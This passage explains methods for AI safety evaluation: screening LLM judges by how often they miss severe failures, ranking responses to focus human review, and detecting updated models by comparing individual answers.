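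Rank agreement is also an easy way to screen judges. It can rule out a judge that doesn't reproduce the order from a trusted judge or from human labels, but a judge that passes still needs a check on severe cases. Gautam and colleagues compared small local judges with GPT-5 and counted how often each gave a harmless grade to a conversation that GPT-5 had graded as critical or high in severity. The smallest judge did so in 44% of cases, two larger ones in about 10%, and GPT-5 itself in 4% when compared with its own grades. If a judge misses 44% of severe failures, 300 trials with no detected failure put the upper limit on the severe failure rate at about 1.8% instead of 1%.

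Ranking responses also helps human review, because reviewers can read only a limited number of them. Suppose 50 of 10,000 responses are severe failures and reviewers have time to read 500. If a judge places 40 of the 50 in its top 500, reviewers will find 40, while a random selection of 500 would contain two or three. The share of severe failures that reach reviewers measures this benefit better than a rank correlation over all 10,000 responses, which depends mostly on the order of the harmless ones. To estimate that share, reviewers also have to read a random sample of the responses ranked below the top 500.

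A change in a model's position among a fixed set of other models may mean that its provider has updated it, but a model can also change without changing position. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-question test could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models by their ability on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs were too close in ability to separate, yet the models in such a pair still typically gave different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 questions. When the researchers compared individual answers instead of overall ability, they correctly identified 13 of 14 models that they had accessed again through an outside service.
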